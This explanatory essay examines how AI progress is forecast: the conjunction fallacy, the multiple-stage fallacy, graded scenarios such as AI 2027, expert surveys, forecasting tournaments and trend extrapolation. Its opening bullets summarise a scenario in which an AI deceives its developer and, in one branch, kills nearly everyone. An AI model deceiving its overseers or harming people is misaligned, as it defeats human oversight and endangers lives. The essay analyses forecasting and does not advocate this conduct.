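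- *actors with motives*: a fictional company, OpenBrain, wants to beat its American rivals and a Chinese one, so it builds AI that speeds up AI research;
- *precedents*: to judge how fast factories could switch to making robots, the authors looked at how fast American car plants switched to making bombers in the Second World War;
- *a branching point*: in late 2027 OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is deceiving it, and a committee decides whether to slow down;
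- *an end*: in one branch AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people stay in control of it.

In a smaller, invented example, an analyst starts from the fact that AI agents already do much of the work in programming. The analyst also knows that employers want lower costs and that British wages stagnated for decades while machines took over workers' tasks. In the analyst's scenario, AI becomes able to do most office work by 2031, firms adopt it, they cut staff instead of expanding, and the people they dismiss don't find other jobs. To calculate how likely this is, the analyst estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

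| Step | Probability of the step | Chance that the story gets this far | Chance that it stops here instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Firms adopt it | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| They cut staff rather than expand | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| The workers are not re-employed | 0.4 | 0.096 | 0.144 |

The full scenario has a probability of 9.6%, although three of its four steps are at least as likely as not. Of the five possible endings, the most likely is that AI becomes capable but firms don't adopt it, and the least likely is the analyst's own. The result is sensitive to small errors. Adding 0.1 to each step's probability raises the scenario's probability to 19%, and subtracting 0.1 lowers it to 4%.

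This is the probability of only one path to mass job loss. Mass job loss could also happen if new firms built around AI drove the old ones out of business, so an analyst who wants the total probability has to add up the probabilities of all the paths.

### Why the finished story feels likelier

Adding a step to a story can't make it more probable, because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which B happens. People often judge the longer story more probable, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated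 the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

Students made the same mistake about disasters. They put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people first estimate how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and then don't lower that estimate enough to allow for the chance that the cause never occurs.

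Different people answered the two versions, so the analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered. Their higher figure would then be reasonable, and the other group's mistake would be a lack of imagination. But people also break the rule when they see both statements together. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%, so the apparent link between age and illness caused much of the error.

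Another of their experiments bears on forecasts that rely on executives' motives. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several things he might have done. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. Other students were given the narrower possibility that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive had this effect when it explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and wasn't obvious beforehand. An executive's account of competitive pressure can easily meet all three conditions. "A laboratory releases an unsafe model because it is about to lose its largest customer" is less likely to come true than "a laboratory releases an unsafe model", even though it is a better story.

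Counting cases helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate percentages of men in a health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for older men with heart attacks than for all men with heart attacks. Only 25% did so when asked how many men out of 100. The analyst with the job-loss story could likewise imagine 100 futures. The first step happens in 80 of them, the second also happens in 48, the third in 24 and the last in about 10.

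Readers of a published scenario rarely get such help, because the shorter story isn't printed beside the longer one. In *Burdensome Details*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that correcting oneself in a direct comparison doesn't solve the general problem. He worries about futurists who write detailed histories of the future, and about readers who accept a large set of unsupported claims because a few in the middle sound strong.

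### Imagining more scenarios

Considering several futures instead of one can make people's probabilities inconsistent. Consultants have long sold scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, and Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, tried such exercises on political experts. According to a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible futures of Canada added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. After the experts had explored various ways the country might break up, the probabilities added up to 158%.

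Tetlock's explanation is that a story in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta flirts with the United States is more vivid than the vague "Canada falls apart". Each story seems plausible while the expert is thinking about it, and the alternatives become hard to keep in mind. The exercise also led the experts to give higher probabilities to events that never happened. "Foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded people who draw on many ideas, were the worst affected when they worked in their own field. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one theory, dismissed the strange possibilities and did better.

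The arithmetic was wrong whatever happened to Canada, but it is less certain that the forecasts became less accurate. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only 50.6% to 49.4% in 1995, so it was reasonable for an expert to take a break-up seriously. The hedgehogs' resistance also has a drawback. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001), experts with strong theories were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way, and people who think like this will probably underestimate the chance of surprises.

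A forecaster can catch the Canadian error by listing every outcome and adding up the probabilities. If they total 158%, dividing each by 1.58 turns a 40% probability into about 25%. This brings the total back to 100% but doesn't show which outcomes the storytelling inflated most. One likely bias, which Tversky and Kahneman identified, is to give failure too little weight. A plan's success makes a single coherent story, but the plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

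### Multiplying until nothing can happen

A forecaster who takes all this seriously can make the opposite mistake. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Assuming a 50% chance of surviving each one, he put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". A candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that make the fifth easier, so the stages were not independent.

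*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most elaborate calculation of this kind about AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer with several high finishes in forecasting competitions, wrote it for a contest whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. By transformative AGI they meant AI and robots that do nearly all valuable work, at scale, for less than $25 an hour. They thought this required ten steps.

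| Step | Their probability | Events up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | Great progress in programming and mathematics; not settled |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Partly true of tasks on a screen |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | True of some tasks; open for the full range |
| Firms build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | Not yet |
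| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Growing fast; the amount needed is unknown |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% | Pauses of days or weeks after incidents |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Depressions don't | 95% | No derailment so far |

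The product is 0.4%. The lowest figure, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computer hardware was about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less cost-efficient than brains, and expected it to gain no more than two within 15 years. AGI would therefore have to run on roughly a thousandth of the brain's computing power. They were 80% sure that the computing power AGI needs would fall within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. A normal curve with that spread gives a 17% chance of a thousandth or less, close to their figure. Another tenfold gain in hardware cost-efficiency would raise this to 26%.

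Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework with ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. They name two errors that would make such a framework unfair: ignoring other routes to the same outcome, and estimating a step as if the earlier ones had not succeeded. They believe they avoided both. For example, their steps don't assume any particular algorithm. They also expect a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than today's, but to face a higher risk of war.

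This answers some of the criticism, but their treatment of derailments is still open to it. The last five steps have a combined probability of 38%, so the estimate could not exceed 38% even if every technical step were certain to succeed. A war in 2035 can't stop AGI that arrives in 2033, and a war in 2028 that delays AGI from 2034 to 2039 still leaves it arriving before 2043. The chance of derailment should therefore be much lower in futures where the technical steps come early, and those are the futures in which AGI by 2043 is most likely. The robot step also excludes a scenario that many people would call transformative, in which AI does all the desk work and directs human workers in physical tasks.

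Raising the individual probabilities isn't enough to justify a high forecast. If a critic keeps the 60% for algorithms and raises the next four steps to 80%, 50%, 80% and 70%, the result is still only about 5%. Anyone who believes the probability is 30% has to reject the structure or the definition, not just call the two forecasters pessimistic.

No step has clearly succeeded or failed yet. For the second step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI would need new ways to practise skills in simulation or in parallel. Developers now train agents on huge numbers of simulated programming tasks at once, but driving and plumbing are harder to simulate. As for cost, a subscription to the best coding agents can be hundreds of dollars a month, while a full-time worker at $25 an hour costs about $4,000 a month. But the agents can't do everything that worker does, and the subscription may not cover what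 they cost to run.

The chance of avoiding a derailment until 2043 has also risen a little, because three and a half years have passed without one. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would have risen from 38% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk to rise as AGI approaches, so the true gain is probably smaller.

### How published scenarios have done

Detailed scenarios make many predictions that can be checked. The AI 2027 team graded its own in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, the team calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. It averaged these scores within categories and then across them, and concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025.

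The result depended heavily on the choice of average. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figure, although 84% would have looked better, because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative than what the models could do.

The individual results were uneven:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, the story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, or about a fifth of the predicted gain.
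- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- A company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.
- The leading American laboratories were within about two months of one another. The story gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine.

The length of programming task that AI could complete was on pace (104%) compared with a central path from the team's model, but well behind (66%) compared with the path on the team's originally published graph, which contained an error.

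The hardest prediction to grade was how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the whole scenario. After AI 2027 came out, a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The AI Futures Project then decided it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. Its revised estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. The grade therefore compares the team's original estimates with its revised ones, and a defender of the scenario explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from the lowered estimate for early 2025.

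The team later put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the 2026 predictions can be checked against company accounts. In the story, the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $69 billion a year, and its shares started trading in November at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The story's revenue figure was therefore too low and its valuation somewhat too high.

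AI 2027's descriptive predictions mostly did well, but some were easy. The team acknowledged that a passage on how companies train models was already true at publication. Claims about whether a model shares its makers' goals are a worse test because, as a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected, nobody can grade them until something goes wrong. An outside reviewer in Observer (2026) judged that the scenario was right about the uneven success of agents but expected economic disruption too late, since young graduates were already struggling to find work. The reviewer used no scoring method, and the evidence that AI caused the graduates' troubles is still disputed.

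The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 is also weak evidence for its boldest prediction, that AI will take over AI research and become superintelligent within a year. Assuming 65% of the predicted pace and slower growth in computing power, the team expected that transition to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. This adjustment assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed.

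One wrong assumption about speed can ruin an otherwise careful forecast. A reader in the same discussion quoted a review of Ajeya Cotra's brain-based model of AGI timelines. According to the review, Cotra predicted spending and the price of computing well but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 4, and 200% multiplies it by 243.

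Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and foresaw the spread of chatbots and American restrictions on exporting AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. The chip restrictions came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the expected wave of AI propaganda didn't appear. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and co-wrote AI 2027, gave this verdict while introducing the new scenario to his readers. Kokotajlo's success is still impressive, but people remember the post because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the forgotten scenarios from 2021 that went wrong.

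Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and an arms race between the United States and China. In March 2026 a reader had Claude check the main claims against current evidence and had Google's Gemini criticise the results. Claude called revenue the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected a company to reach $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 and the highest figure Claude found was $60 billion. Other readers replied that the gap was less than a factor of two and that months remained. They also pointed out that the grading had neglected China, which is central to the essay, so the first reader added a section on it. Another reader, who keeps a running scorecard, marks three predictions as on track (AI's capabilities, the growth of computing,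 and capital spending), one as wrong (that freely downloadable models would fall far behind), and two as open, including AGI by 2027.

No independent grader has fully scored any of these three scenarios using rules set in advance. Their record suggests that well-informed authors can describe the next year or two of AI surprisingly well. It can't show how often they are right about the dramatic endings, because the predicted dates for those haven't arrived.

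### Counting the same evidence twice

A scenario that draws on both precedents and executives' statements can count the same evidence twice, because the executives know the same history as the analysts. When the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, he was repeating a precedent many analysts had already used. When Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies, he cited the supervisors inside banks, so an analyst who argues for evaluators from the history of banking and then cites Amodei's agreement as further support is using the same precedent twice.

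Counting precedent and motive as separate evidence when they overlap can change a forecast substantially. Suppose an analyst decides that the nuclear arms race triples the odds that AI companies will ignore safety warnings, and that a chief executive's remark about having no choice doubles them. Starting from even odds, this gives 6 to 1, or 86%. But if the executive was only repeating the lesson of the nuclear arms race, and would have said the same whatever rivals were doing, the remark adds no evidence and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. In this case the remark overlaps completely with the precedent, which is a worse problem than the partial overlap among several executives' statements.

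AI 2027 opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. It does not list those forecasts among its materials, so it may cite them only to show that the subject is serious. It does list experience at OpenAI, so a reader who treats the scenario as independent confirmation of what OpenAI's leaders say is probably counting some of the same beliefs twice. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make them wrong in the same direction.

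The remedy is to ask what the speaker knows that the analyst doesn't. An executive may have new information about how fast the company's unreleased models are improving, but not about the Manhattan Project.

### Forecasts that alter the outcome

A forecast about AI can affect the outcome it predicts by changing what companies and governments do. The standard example of this effect is Moore's Law, which began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a regular rate. Sarma and colleagues quote his later remark that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip maker knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that rate. The American chip industry's association used the law as the baseline for its technology plans. The law's long success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that other technological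 trends will continue, unless an industry organises itself around them too.

Forecasts of AGI can work the same way by drawing in money. After publishing "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025 and bet on companies that would profit if he was right. Forecasts can also create rivals. Altman's belief that someone would build powerful AI anyway helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, which sped up the race.

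A warning can make a disaster less likely if it persuades governments to act. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. If officials respond to such a story by passing rules that prevent the disaster in it, graders will mark the disaster as a failed prediction. Suppose that a disaster has a 40% chance if the government does nothing and a 20% chance if it acts, and that a published warning gives the government a 50% chance of acting. The disaster then has a 30% chance after publication. A forecaster who publishes 40% will look too pessimistic on average, even though 40% was the correct probability if the government did nothing, which is what the government needed to know.

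The solution is to publish two probabilities, one if the scenario's readers act on it and one if they don't. Sarma and colleagues think that officials have neglected forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare 20% whether anything they do would change it. Conditional forecasts are harder to score, since only one of the conditions comes true, but they show which part of the scenario depends on what its readers do.

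### Scenarios as preparation

Many scenario writers would reply that they are trying to help people prepare, and that a story can do this without being likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through events in detail produces specific hypotheses people can examine, even when a particular one is improbable. He and his colleagues tried to make the story as plausible as that level of detail allowed. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time they published.

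Despite their warnings, Tversky and Kahneman agreed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. The most famous example is from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners described to managers how producing countries might force up the price of oil, and Shell was better prepared than most of its competitors when prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. That account comes largely from the planners, and companies seldom publicise scenarios that didn't happen.

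Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments using AI scenarios agree in advance on events that would trigger a review of their plans, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects unaided or doing more than half of AI research. Officials would also match each decision to the evidence it needs, since help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, while security measures have to follow what the models can do. They would prepare for the more difficult scenarios too, because the tools they develop for these often work in milder ones.

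This defence has limits. AI 2027 calls its scenario a "best guess", which is a prediction, so its own team and others are right to grade it. Money spent preparing for one scenario also can't be spent on the others, so a planner has to consider how likely each one is.

Rough probabilities are often enough for planning. Suppose that a retraining scheme would save $100 billion if the hypothetical job-loss scenario came true, and nothing otherwise. If the scheme costs $2 billion, it is worth setting up as long as the scenario's probability is above 2%, and even the analyst's lowest estimate was 4%. If it costs $10 billion, the threshold rises to 10%, which is near the middle of the analyst's range of 4% to 19%, so the government needs a better forecast before it decides.

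## How the results compare with base rates, expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

A direct test of this way of forecasting would ask several groups at once the same questions about what will happen by specific dates. One group would reason from past technologies and executives' statements, another would start from base rates, and a third would consist of AI researchers. A simple program would also produce forecasts by extending each measured trend. No such study is well known. The closest substitute is an informal comparison of executives' public forecasts with what other people expected over the same months.

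### Eighteen months of fast progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. As a rule of thumb, he says that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

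Many of his figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
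| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Three of Todd's own five forecasts were within the ranges he had given, and the two on test scores were much too low. He thinks he may have been too optimistic only about the leading companies' revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

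Executives predicted what AI would be able to do by 2026 more accurately than the surveys of experts and superforecasters, which were more conservative. A reader of Todd's original article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, had called the executives' statements a weak data point compared with those surveys. Todd's rule also roughly fits Amodei's prediction about code, which had nearly come true at Anthropic after 14 months, but not Musk's prediction of a coast-to-coast drive, which took nine years to come true.

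How well the forecasts score depends on how much credit late ones get. AI Forecast Ledger gives late forecasts no credit, and the only forecast it has counted as correct so far is that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

Todd's comparison has several weaknesses. He scored the groups informally and graded his own forecasts, though harshly. Panel members answered fixed questions, while executives chose their own subjects and wording. The questions also overlap, because a model that reasons better will score higher on mathematics, programming and long software tasks.

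A bigger problem is that all the forecasts cover one period of fast progress. In such a period, the people who expect the most progress will look the most accurate, even if they know no more than anyone else. Someone who always says "next year" would have done well on AI mathematics in 2025 but badly on self-driving cars in 2017. Testing whether optimists know more requires questions on which optimistic forecasts could turn out to be wrong.

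### The tournament that ended before ChatGPT

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months making predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers wanted participants both to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

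Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests and in competition. Each percentage is the probability that a group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
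|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' average forecast was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%, so the results surprised both groups. Experts had expected the Olympiad medal in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

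If the four results were independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts would be about 65 to 1, found by multiplying the ratios between the two columns. But all four depend on how well language models reason. If they count as a single result, the ratio is closer to the fourth root of 65, or 2.8 to 1. That is still evidence that the experts understood AI better, but it isn't overwhelming.

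The climate questions make it less likely that the experts did better on AI because they knew more. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two fields had different experts, but the pattern suggests that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject. Executives probably share this bias, and they also have a financial incentive to be optimistic because they have shares to sell.

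Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

However, individual participants did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by roughly one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change prediction and none that it beat the trend.

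The no-change rule, a crude base rate, did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. It would have failed completely on the four AI questions. Someone who forecasts AI from history should therefore expect base rates to get most questions right but miss some of the most important ones.

Superforecasters have done well on other subjects. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Most of the questions were about geopolitics, where it is usually right to assume that little will change. The same assumption probably misled superforecasters about AI.

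AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments too. In September 2026, one won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. The questions covered events of all kinds, so the win doesn't show that AI can forecast its own progress better than people can.

### A panel that keeps changing its mind

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel answers new questions every month and sometimes answers old ones again, so researchers can see how forecasts change.

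In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale based on precedents, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over those nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

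The spring survey also included a question about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

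It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

By 2039 it is about 20%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians from separate questions is only an approximation.)

The institute once made a similar mistake. Panel members had predicted how the panel would later judge AI's progress, and the institute reported their answers as if they were probabilities of the progress itself. A member who expects 30% of the panel to call progress rapid may be certain that it won't be rapid and just expect some colleagues to disagree. The institute revised its report after readers objected.

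Executives expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. Sam Altman expects it before January 2029. If that was a forecast about four years ahead, Todd's rule would move the date to 2037 at the latest, which is still earlier than the panel's 25% mark. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's definition of AGI is easier to meet. Nobody knows whether a rule based on forecasts of a few months works for forecasts of several years.

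### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In the first survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their estimates with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. But the researchers expected games and robotics to advance faster than they did, and language and programming to advance more slowly. Forecasts in the next survey, a few months before ChatGPT's release, were less accurate.

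The researchers' dates for more distant events are much less stable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues also report that the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Researchers give earlier dates when asked for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving than when asked for the chance that it arrives by a fixed year. A comparison between a chief executive's date and the experts' dates can therefore depend on which question the experts answered.

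Large revisions in one direction can mean that forecasters are reacting too slowly, since anyone who already knows which way their next revision will go should make it now. The researchers' medians and the LEAP panel's expectations have both moved earlier, which suggests that both groups were too slow, though they may have caught up since.

The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered another AI Impacts survey. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the result, and doing so could take years. If it holds, AI solved a major open problem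 less than two years after the survey, compared with the median forecast of about thirty years.

Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, came closer. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that he thought AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

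Forecasts of distant dates have long been uninformative. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Both experts and non-experts most often put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from the ones that had already failed. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 and the LEAP experts' 2050 are each 24 years after the survey that produced them. That could be a coincidence, but in every decade since the 1950s, a date a generation away has been near enough to interest people and too far away to embarrass the forecaster soon.

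Forecasts are much more accurate when they cover a named test and a deadline one year away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

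The group in Epoch AI's review predicted the December 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, which complicates Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel and made his forecast later in the year, yet he expected a lower score for December 2026 than the group did for December 2025. The two questions may have counted different problems. Even so, the group's success shows that a survey can predict AI progress well if respondents follow the field closely and the deadline is near.

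Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer one reason for the difference. Most attempts to forecast AI had gone badly, and most had tried to predict machine intelligence in general, for which no measure exists. Experts they consulted ranked checking old forecasts among the highest research priorities.

### Extending the line

Extrapolation has a better record than most human judgment, but it still requires choices that can greatly change the forecast. On the FrontierMath benchmark, for example, the best score rose from 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 to about 41% a year later. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 70% for September 2026, but the actual score was 94%.

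A straight line is the wrong shape, because scores can't pass 100% and gains near the bottom are harder than they look. Todd says he made this mistake when he treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%. A better scale is the odds of a correct answer, which is the share right divided by the share wrong. In 2025 the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69, or about 34 times. At the same rate, nine more months would give

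0.69 × 34^0.75 ≈ 9.7

Odds of 9.7 correspond to a score of 91%, close to the actual result. But o3 had scored 24% when OpenAI announced it, and starting from 24% instead of 2%, the same calculation gives only 55%. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have used either starting point and would have needed judgment to choose between them. Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in the test in June 2026, so the later scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

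The choice of period matters just as much for METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that AI completes with a given success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. When the spring LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the time horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

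The panel may have been following an outdated trend. In METR's data from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. With 8.4 months left in the year, that rate gives

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

This equals the experts' median. The UK's AI Security Institute has since estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, which gives 6 hours, the same as Todd's forecast. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, has also risen faster since 2024. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last, and Todd says he often split the difference between it and the long-run average. The recent trend turned out to be the better guide, but in some earlier periods the long-run average would have been.

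Others think the trend lines measure the wrong tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real work involved messier tasks than METR's, and AI could handle only much shorter ones. The length of the tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. The comparison is imperfect, because people may give agents harder work as the agents improve, and it includes little data from Anthropic. Still, it suggests that extending METR's line may correctly predict METR's next result but overestimate what AI can do in real work.

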